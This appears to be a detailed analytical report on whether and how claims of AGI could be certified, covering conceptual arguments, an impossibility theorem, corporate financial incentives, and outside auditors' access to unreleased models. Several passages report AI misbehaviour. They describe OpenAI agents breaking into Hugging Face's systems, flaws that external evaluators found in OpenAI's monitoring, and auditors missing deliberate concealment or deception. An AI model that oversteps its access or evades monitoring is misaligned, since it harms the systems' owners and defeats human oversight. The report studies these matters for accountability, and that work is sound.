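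They also offered an explanation for why there are so many definitions. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, such as mass unemployment or rapid economic growth. Tests can examine only the system itself, and its abilities don't reliably predict its effects, which depend on prices, laws, habits and what other tools exist. A definition based on effects can therefore be applied only long afterwards, while one based on abilities may have little to do with what people wanted to know. On this view, even a flawless certification could give governments and businesses no reason to change their plans.

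This argument works well against treating AGI as the day when everything changes, but less well against rulings on narrower abilities. A model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous as soon as a few people have access to it, whether or not most businesses have adopted it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems before the economy had adjusted. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an ability from the power to use it, and think society can control that power. If they are right, verdicts on specific abilities are still useful for deciding which kinds of access to restrict.

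Their critics would mostly dispute the pace. If AI systems could take over AI research, progress might speed up before the rest of the economy had adapted, and reaching that ability would look much more like a milestone. Anthropic wrote its research threshold to detect the start of such a speedup.

A contract also doesn't need a milestone. Microsoft and OpenAI could agree to end a payment on December 31, 2030, regardless of what AI can do by then.

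### AGI as a contested concept

In a 1956 paper, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described another reason a question can be hard to settle officially. He called some concepts, such as art and democracy, "essentially contested". People agree that such a word names something valuable, but disagree about which of its parts matter most. Two people can disagree about whether democracy is mainly about majority rule or equal participation, even if both argue well and accept the same facts. More evidence won't end their dispute.

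AGI fits this description fairly well. Calling a system AGI is praise, or at least a claim that it has achieved something. The idea combines breadth, learning, autonomy and usefulness at work, and people rank these differently. Gallie also thought that the parties to such a dispute look back to a shared example and try to interpret its achievement. In the AGI debate that example is human intelligence, which nearly everyone starts from.

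But some of the disagreement may be confusion over words. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. People can stop arguing once they notice that they mean different things. Gallie's idea applies only to the dispute that would remain after everyone cleared up such misunderstandings.

Rulings are possible even when a concept is contested. Courts decide what counts as fair, reasonable or cruel, though philosophers still argue about what those words mean. A judge who rules that a punishment is cruel settles what happens to one prisoner without ending the argument over cruelty. A certifier of AGI could likewise settle who owes what under a particular agreement, and would overstep only if it claimed to have settled what AGI is.

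### The theorem that no algorithm can certify AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint from January, makes a more sweeping claim: that no algorithm can correctly certify AGI for every possible agent. The preprint first has to turn AGI into something mathematical. An agent counts as AGI only relative to four choices:

- a family of tasks
- a distribution, which fixes how often each task comes up
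- a way of scoring performance
- a budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources

Given these, the agent must satisfy nine conditions. The simplest is breadth. If θ is the pass mark on a task and δ is the share of tasks the agent may fail, breadth requires that

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random from the distribution. With θ at 70% and δ at 10%, the agent must score at least 70% on at least nine tenths of the tasks it meets. The other conditions cover learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, knowing how likely it is to succeed, and respecting constraints.

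The same agent can therefore be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't specify a task distribution. This is a more precise version of Marcus's complaint, and it applies to Huang's post.

Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can destroy the result, but this overstates what the proof shows. Suppose an agent passes everything in the original mix but always fails one kind of task that the mix leaves out. With δ at 10%, the agent would fail the breadth condition only if that kind made up more than a tenth of the new mix. Only an agent already close to the limit could fail after a tiny change.

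The theorem about certification keeps the four choices fixed and has some further assumptions. Every agent and task has a finite description, such as a computer program, and a computer can simulate how they interact. Whether an agent is AGI depends only on its behaviour, so two differently written programs that always behave alike get the same verdict. At least one permitted agent is AGI and at least one isn't. Majumdar defines a certifier as an algorithm that takes any agent's description as input and always stops with the correct answer, yes or no. According to the theorem, no such algorithm exists.

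The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which holds that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others don't. The theorem's usual proof can be adapted to AGI. Suppose a perfect certifier existed, and take any program, such as one that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about prime numbers. Build an agent that first runs this program and starts to act exactly like a known AGI only if the program finishes.

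An agent could be built to run a given program first and act as an AGI only if that program finishes. If the program runs forever, the agent never does anything, so it isn't AGI. A perfect certifier's verdict on the agent would therefore reveal whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work this out for every program, so the perfect certifier can't exist.

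There seems to be a gap when Majumdar applies this to agents with a fixed budget. Rice's theorem concerns programs with no time limit. If an agent has only an hour for each task, a certifier can run it for an hour and check the result. An agent still running its preliminary program when the hour ended would have failed. With a finite list of tasks and no randomness, the certifier could check them all, though it might take a very long time. The preprint doesn't explain why the theorem still holds under such a limit.

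### Why a panel could still judge one system

The theorem would be little obstacle to a panel even if the proof had no gap. It rules out any single method that works for every conceivable agent, including agents designed to defeat it. A panel ruling on Astra would have to judge only one system. Similarly, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will crash, but software engineers can still prove that a particular program won't.

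The theorem also concerns a certifier that is never wrong. Nobody holds examiners, juries or doctors to that standard, and a panel could reach a verdict with a known chance of error. Suppose the panel fixes a distribution of tasks and draws 1,000 of them at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, guarantees that the share the system passes will be within about 4.3 percentage points of its true pass rate at least 95% of the time. If the system passed 97% of the sample and the criterion required 90%, the panel could be confident that the system met the breadth condition.

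Another theorem in the same preprint supports this. It bounds the average difference between an agent's score on a sample of tasks and its score on the whole distribution by √(2I/n), where n is the number of tasks in the sample and I measures how much the agent has absorbed from those tasks. If I is 2, the bound is 10 percentage points with 400 tasks and 1 point with 40,000. If the agent has learned nothing from the sampled tasks, I is zero and the two scores are equal on average, which is the mathematical case for keeping test questions secret.

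If the preprint's argument holds, no fully general method of self-certification is possible. Majumdar thinks this undermines plans in which an AI system improves itself by checking that each successor is still AGI. But a system, like a panel, could test its successor on a sample of tasks and accept some risk of error.

The mathematics is therefore a reason to write down the tasks, scoring and budget before asking for a verdict, but not a reason to do without a certifier. People would still have to choose all three, and no theorem can determine which tasks Microsoft or a legislature should care about.

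### September 2026 without an arbiter

Nobody had the job of ruling on the claims about Astra, and the claims apparently had very little effect on relations between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's remarks could have started an argument over whether they amounted to a declaration that the expert panel had to verify. But by September 2026, OpenAI's payments no longer depended on AGI. Siegler thought Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term and saw no downside for OpenAI in doing so.

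Reporters did some of an arbiter's work. Business Standard compared Astra with the two parts of the Charter's definition and found that it had moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. It also warned that the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 needs a caveat whenever it is quoted. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* suggested that Huang's motive was to sell chips. Fox Business's headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026), attributed the claim to Huang. A reader's impression of whether AGI existed could easily have depended on which of these articles they saw.

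For investors, the number of processors was probably more useful than the word AGI. UNIAN took the 400,000 processors on the way as a sign that demand for computing power would keep growing, which could be true whether or not Astra is called AGI.

No procedure required officials to respond when Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American pre-release review Brockman had cited is voluntary and by its own terms has no power to clear a model for release, and that Europe has no pre-release check. No commitment in the White House accord later that month depended on AGI.

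Much of this supports the view that no arbiter is needed. The claims caused no legal crisis, and readers could compare Astra with published tests within a week. But the lack of a ruling also made the claims very easy to make. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang had already declared the arrival of AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. An official body could hardly have announced AGI again a few months later without explaining what was wrong with its first announcement.

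## Who gains from announcing AGI and who gains from denying it

Several reporters covering the September 2026 claims noted that Jensen Huang sells chips and that OpenAI had a new model to promote. Neither fact makes the claims false, but a certifier has to convince people who can't check the evidence, and they have little reason to trust someone who profits from one answer. Nearly everyone proposed as a certifier has an interest in the result. Developers sell the models, test keepers take money from companies they test, and token holders can bet on a question they are deciding. Most of these interests are hard to measure, but the old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI allows a rough calculation.

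### What a verdict would have cost Microsoft

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had to pay Microsoft part of its revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. The companies did not publish the percentage, but a source told CNBC it was 20% (Quartz, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*, Microsoft got this share and the right to resell OpenAI's models in return for investing roughly $13 billion.

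Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That figure is unconfirmed. It is nearly three times the rate of $2 billion a month that OpenAI gave in March, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. If it is right, verification of AGI would have ended payments of $14 billion a year, more than Microsoft's whole investment.

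Microsoft would have recovered some of this as a shareholder, because OpenAI would have kept the money. With about 27% of OpenAI, its share of the saving was at most $3.8 billion. For annual revenue R, Microsoft's net loss is

0.20 × R × (1 − 0.27) = 0.146R

| OpenAI's annual revenue | Payments that end | Microsoft's part of the saving | Microsoft's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (its approximate rate in 2025) | $4.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
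| $36 billion | $7.2 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| $70 billion | $14.0 billion | $3.8 billion | $10.2 billion |

The middle row uses the revenue that OpenAI expected for all of 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. It is much lower than $70 billion partly because the $70 billion is a recurring rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, and OpenAI was growing quickly.

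OpenAI's other shareholders would have gained whatever Microsoft lost. The published terms set no deadline for the panel, and at $70 billion of revenue, each month of deliberation would have been worth about $850 million to Microsoft, even if panel members were delaying only because they honestly wanted more evidence.

The calculation leaves out three factors that could reduce Microsoft's loss. The October terms spread the payments over a longer period, so the payments lost in any one year might have been less than 20% of that year's revenue. Microsoft would also have owed tax on the lost income, so its after-tax loss would have been smaller. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that each company was paying part of its AI revenue to the other, so if verification had ended both payments, Microsoft would also have saved money.

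OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, dilution cut its stake from 27% to about 23%. That raises Microsoft's net loss to $10.8 billion when OpenAI's revenue is $70 billion.

The largest omission is the effect of the verdict on OpenAI's share price. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before the new investment, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). At that valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth about $197 billion. If an announcement of AGI had raised the stake's value by 5% for reasons unrelated to the saved payments, Microsoft would have roughly broken even on the first year. Breaking even over five such years would have taken a rise of about 26%. Nobody knows whether investors would have reacted that strongly, so whether Microsoft stood to gain or lose is less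 certain than the table suggests.

### After April 2026

Under the April 2026 amendment, a verdict on AGI no longer affects these payments. Apart from any research rights that survived the amendment, Microsoft is now in much the same position as other large shareholders, who benefit if an announcement of AGI makes their shares more valuable.

This removed OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI early to save money. It also removed Microsoft's incentive to dispute a weak claim, which had been stronger than any other critic's. Under the October terms, Microsoft could have lost billions of dollars a year if a panel accepted such a claim, so it would have hired good lawyers and experts to challenge it. No company is known to have a comparable financial reason to contest a claim of AGI today.

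### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of it to come later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* cited a report by The Information that the $35 billion would depend on either an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not verify the report. By the end of March, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times had stated the condition as fact.

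Amazon's public documents don't show whether reaching AGI is one of the milestones that would require it to buy more OpenAI shares. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says that the company could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them all if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. GeekWire found that Amazon had redacted the definition of the milestone in the public copy of the agreement.

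Altman told CNBC at the time, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone for Amazon's payment was not AGI. The quote is weak evidence for that, because the reported condition would have required Amazon to pay when OpenAI reached AGI and would not have let anyone end the deal.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI could have collected $35 billion within days of declaring it, but it would have had to hand over shares in return. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) covers 50.9 million shares, which works out at about $688 each. If the shares were worth more than that, Amazon would have wanted to buy them anyway. The milestone would have mattered most if they were worth less, so it was closer to insurance for OpenAI than to a reward. OpenAI would have had the strongest reason to declare AGI when investors were losing confidence in the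 company.

Amazon has now paid the full $35 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid.

The first of those payments was probably voluntary, because a milestone notice would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares that the law then allowed it to buy, though Amazon also redacted part of that clause. The second could have been voluntary or compulsory. Amazon had a good commercial reason to buy, since SmartAsset reports that OpenAI has discussed raising money at a valuation of more than $1.2 trillion. The two companies probably did not privately agree that AGI had arrived, but outsiders cannot rule this out because of the redactions.

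### Share sales and legal liability

OpenAI took its first formal step towards a stock market listing on June 8, 2026, when it submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that the company had not decided when to list. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*, reports that market watchers saw the fifth of OpenAI's revenue that goes to Microsoft as a burden on a listing, along with thin margins and continuing losses.

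Under the October terms, a verdict of AGI would have removed that burden. Now it can help a listing only by changing what investors expect, though the amounts could still be large. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, an announcement that raises its value by 1% gains its shareholders $10 billion, about the same as Microsoft's net loss for a year in the earlier example.

However, not every shareholder could profit from a brief jump in OpenAI's share price. Amazon expects a customary lock-up after a listing, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese report on Amazon's quarterly filing. Amazon would have to hold its shares for a time, so it could profit from a rise only if it lasted until Amazon could sell.

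American securities law discourages false claims, especially precise ones. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a false statement of material fact in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. Opinions are harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Investors suing over remarks outside the offering documents usually have to show that the speaker knew the remarks were false or was reckless.

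Critics such as Gary Marcus want anyone who claims AGI to define it clearly, but a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against that, because a specific claim can be checked. A company that said in its S-1 filing, "Our system outperforms the median worker in 80% of occupations", would need data to support it. Greg Brockman's statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there", would be very difficult to prove false.

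Anthropic's S-1, which became public on October 26, 2026, shows how a developer describes its technology when investors can sue over the description. Its risk factors run to 93 pages, nearly a third of the filing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They cover "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

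Companies protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong, so such warnings are not necessarily admissions. But they show why investors and regulators may draw opposite conclusions from the same ability. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned that self-improving AI could pass on hard-to-detect flaws and develop too fast for the company to evaluate it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's critical reading of the filing, describes self-improvement as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic announced that it had achieved self-improving AI, it would be telling investors that the plan had worked and regulators that one of its gravest risks had arrived.

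### Chip sellers

Nvidia benefits from excitement about AI as both a supplier to OpenAI and a part-owner of it. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in the same funding round as Amazon. Nvidia already had both ties when Huang congratulated OpenAI on AGI.

He had made a narrower claim on August 26, eleven days before his post. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes him as telling investors on an earnings call that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks" (in translation). He also said the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, and cited an Nvidia system that had used Claude Opus 5 to get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet replied that the system had solved only the public demonstration games, which is not the same as a perfect score on the benchmark.

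Amazon has a similar mix of interests. Amazon (2026) reported that its chip business had passed an annual rate of $25 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both committed to buying large amounts of computing power that runs on its chips. It also reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax in a single quarter, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. A rise in either developer's value helps Amazon, whichever gets the credit for AGI.

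Chip sellers benefit less obviously from the claim that AGI has arrived. A customer who believes it is two years away may buy just as many processors to try to get there first. Huang has an interest in people thinking that more computing power produces better AI, but he could encourage that belief just as easily by saying AGI is coming soon.

### Reasons to deny

A developer has the most to gain from denying that it has reached a level when that level brings duties, as OpenAI's Critical level and the EU's systemic-risk category do. If California adopted the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, a developer near the limit would want to show that its engineers still made the important decisions.

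Governments could unintentionally give developers more reason to deny that a system is AGI by attaching strict rules to the term. Suppose a law required a six-month safety review for any AGI, but none for a system just short of it. A developer that expected to earn $1 billion a month from a new model could lose $6 billion by admitting that the model qualified. It would have good reason to leave one ability, such as long-term memory, unfinished and cite the gap as evidence that the model wasn't AGI. Developers would gain less from staying just under the threshold if the rules took effect in stages as a system's abilities grew.

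Competitors usually benefit from denying one another's claims to have reached AGI, but a contract can reverse this incentive, as it did when Musk asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI.

People without shares can also gain or lose prestige. A researcher who has predicted for twenty years that language models will never be intelligent would be embarrassed by a verdict that one had reached AGI, while a researcher who has warned that AGI is imminent might welcome it. The first laboratory to reach AGI would be remembered for it, which could help it recruit people who want to work on the most important systems, though some of them might prefer a laboratory where the work was unfinished. The effect on recruitment is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

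### What executives said, and when

If contracts controlled how executives talk about AGI, their statements should change when the terms change. Altman's and Brockman's statements fit this only loosely.

| Date | What depended on AGI | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's board could reportedly end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI | Altman no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time |
| Before October 2025 | The same | Microsoft's Satya Nadella is dismissive of companies that declare their own AGI milestones |
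| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, subject to the panel | Altman says OpenAI is not making new deals that stop at AGI |
| Late August 2026 | The payments no longer depend on AGI | Altman expects AGI by the end of 2026, but also calls it "a very poorly defined term" |
| September 3, 2026 | The same | Brockman says he personally thinks "we're there" |

The date in the August row comes from 新智元, which argues that Altman has to deliver AGI before OpenAI lists its shares in 2027. He may well feel that pressure, but neither the listing plans nor the contract can explain why he gave that date at one point and complained about the term "AGI" at another. He made the two statements within days of each other, possibly in the same interview, and the plans and the contract stayed the same.

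Altman also played down AGI in 2024, when declaring it could have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a fight because it still needed Microsoft's money and computing power. But if incentives can explain both declaring AGI and playing it down, Altman's statements are weak evidence that incentives drove them.

Nadella's view closely matches Microsoft's interest, but it is also reasonable, and many people with no stake in Microsoft hold it. Brockman spoke four months after the payments stopped depending on AGI. That timing fits at least three explanations. He may have felt free to say what he already believed, he may have wanted to promote Astra, or Astra may have changed his mind.

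Altman has since made larger claims. He told an audience in Abu Dhabi that AI was now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, according to the Ukrainian report *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу* from 24 Канал. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he said in December that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He was speaking at a conference held by Amazon, which sells OpenAI's models and owns part of the company. Business Standard does not report him using the word AGI there, and he could evidently promote the models without it.

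### Finding a certifier with less at stake

A certifier's members should disclose what they own, who has paid them, and what they have predicted in public, so that readers can judge their interests. The companies should also disclose which contracts depend on the ruling. If Amazon's redacted milestone had been AGI, an independent expert could have ruled on it without knowing that $35 billion might move within days.

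Disclosure can't produce experts with no stake. Ordinary index funds hold shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so almost anyone with a pension has a small financial interest in how AI companies perform. If share prices rise by 5%, someone with $20,000 of Nvidia stock in a retirement fund gains $1,000, while a former OpenAI employee with $5 million of shares in the company gains $250,000. A sensible rule would accept the first person and exclude the second until they sold their shares.

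The certifier's fee should be the same whatever the verdict, and the companies should pay it into an independent account before the work begins. Daily fees would reward delay, and delay would have suited Microsoft under the October terms. A fixed fee isn't enough if the developer chooses the next certifier, because a certifier who hopes to be rehired has a reason to please the developer. Limiting certifiers to a single term would remove that incentive, but it would also mean losing experienced people.

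Neither party should appoint the certifier. Microsoft and OpenAI could have asked an arbitration institution to choose from a list of qualified people, much as Kurzweil and Kapor named the Long Now Foundation as a fallback. An outside appointer is particularly useful when both parties might want the same answer. Since April 2026, both companies could gain from a rise in OpenAI's share price, so a panel with one member from each would no longer balance opposing interests.

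Some bias would remain, because the people who know most about AI have usually said publicly when they expect AGI, and they would like to be right. The appointer could choose some who expected it early and some who expected it late, and require each to publish reasons for their vote.

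## Whether outsiders can examine the models that matter

A certifier with no stake in the verdict can still get it wrong by examining the wrong model. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. Anyone who judges OpenAI by the best model it sells may overlook a better one it has already built.

### How far behind outsiders are

Developers rarely disclose when their staff first used a model, so the first public mention of it gives only the minimum time the developer had it before customers did.

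| OpenAI model | First public mention | What outsiders examined before release | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | December 2024 | ARC Prize ran it on hidden puzzles | A different version came out in April 2025 |
| Olympiad model | July 19, 2025 | Former medallists graded its written proofs | Not planned for months |
| Astra | By August 7, 2026 | ARC Prize ran it on hidden games | September 3, 2026 |
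| Mathematics model | September 8, 2026 | Mathematicians read its proofs | Still unreleased on October 6, 2026 |

Even in the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the model's release, a certifier could have been misled. Someone testing OpenAI's released models that August would have examined GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI was already testing Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3.

Outside testers who get early access to a model may still not be examining the company's newest system. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In the same week, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. American and British government testers got ChatGPT Agent before the public did, but according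 to Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, it ran on an earlier version of the olympiad system, built on an older base model.

### What each grade of access allows

Access comes in grades, and assessors usually get the deeper ones in addition to the shallower ones.

| Access | What a certifier can do with it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the released product | What customers can get the model to do |
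| Early interface | Run tests before release | What that version could do on that date |
| Safeguards removed | Make requests that the released version refuses | Whether the model has an ability that its refusals hide |
| Reasoning traces | Read what the model writes while it works | Whether it solved the problem or found a shortcut |
| Training records | Inspect data, earlier versions and internal test results | Whether it had seen the answers, and whether the developer reported only its best results |
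| Staff interviews | Question the people who built and tested it | What the documents leave out, including other models |

Testing a model through its public interface can't reliably show that it lacks a capability. Astra refuses most forbidden cyber requests, so a customer who made them would learn little about its abilities. A certifier needs access to the version without safeguards to find out whether the model can do what those requests ask.

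Reasoning traces help outsiders tell how a model reached a correct answer when there are several possible ways. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the person running the site didn't know of a solution. A record of the model's searches would have shown an outsider where the solutions came from, though a trace can omit things that influenced an answer.

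How much access a certifier needs depends on whether the developer is claiming AGI or denying it. A developer that claims AGI will want the certifier to see its model at its best, and a few weeks with that model may be enough. A denial covers every model the developer has, including any the certifier has never heard of. To check it, the certifier would need a list of the developer's large training runs, some way to confirm that the list was complete, and freedom to talk to staff.

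### What the outside testers received

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of o3. METR also tested GPT-5, measuring how long a task it could complete.

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, tested ChatGPT Agent before and after its release. It found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. CAISI's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), got deeper access. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that AISI received prototypes, internal policies and versions with some protections lifted, and could see the reasoning of models that OpenAI used for monitoring. AISI studied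 ChatGPT Agent and the forthcoming GPT-5 for biological misuse, met OpenAI weekly and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

These are good conditions for answering a narrow question about safety, but they depended on OpenAI's consent, since OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes both agreements as voluntary. A government institute that wanted to decide whether a model was AGI would have had no right to the same access.

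In 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit were briefly allowed into OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this limitation comes from the investigators' own report.

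METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who had to use OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

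The two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the organisations could not independently disclose the redacted material. The summary came out on October 22, when the system it described was three months old. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

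Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. If a certifier had to accept the same condition, the developer could stop it from publishing the evidence for an unfavourable verdict.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, has proposed a scale for how far readers should trust findings made on such different terms. Miles Brundage, one of its founders, also devised the ten-task test of AGI with Gary Marcus. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their practices against relevant standards.

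AVERI's steps, called AI Assurance Levels, describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's precautions are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Typically a few weeks; an interface to several versions, their reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
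| 2: moderate | Months; some access to model internals, training logs, safety documents and staff | Careless testing and selective reporting | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

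AVERI designed the scale for safety and security, but it works reasonably well for AGI. A Level 1 audit might be enough to confirm a claim about one named model if the auditor is good at bringing out its abilities. Confirming that a company has no AGI would require a Level 3 audit, because the lower levels can miss entire models. Even an accurate audit of a company's flagship product could mislead people who took it as a finding about everything the company had built.

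An auditor also has to check that the model it examined is the one the verdict will cover. At Level 2, auditors would do this by comparing the models' statistical signatures. That check would have been useful for o3, because the model OpenAI released was different from the one ARC Prize had tested.

AVERI roughly estimates costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for Level 1, $1 million or more for Level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These amounts are far less than the $850 million a month that a delayed verdict might have been worth to Microsoft. Skilled auditors and secure ways of giving them access are probably harder to find than the money. AVERI thought Level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, but only if companies and governments soon invested significantly.

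Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI is a think tank and does not plan to perform audits. It would therefore earn no fees from recommending expensive audits, though it still depends on donors who want more auditing. For audits at Level 3 and above, AVERI wants someone other than the audited company to pay.

### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million under its own rules. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it because it was so hard to read.

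OpenAI followed this on October 6 with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power it used, and many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

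Outsiders can judge a proof without trusting whoever produced it. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about. But not all of OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's mathematical advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them.

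If the proofs hold up, they are strong evidence that OpenAI has some combination of models, computers and people that can do outstanding mathematics, which very few people can do. They don't show how much each part contributed.

The numbers OpenAI released don't show the success rate or how much computing power varied between results. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives 9.3%, but this isn't a success rate, because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. OpenAI also reported that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but the average would also be three hours if 371 results had taken one hour each and one had taken 745.

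OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. The Navier–Stokes proof instead took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing power, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although the advisory group had recommended disclosing prompts and costs. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the claims about single agents as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

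Researchers can run a model on the same prompt many times. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A reader who sees only the successful proof can't tell whether it came from the first attempt or the hundredth.

The manuscripts would contribute little to a verdict on AGI. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so the new model couldn't score higher by solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The proofs also provide little evidence of whether the new model has long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacked.

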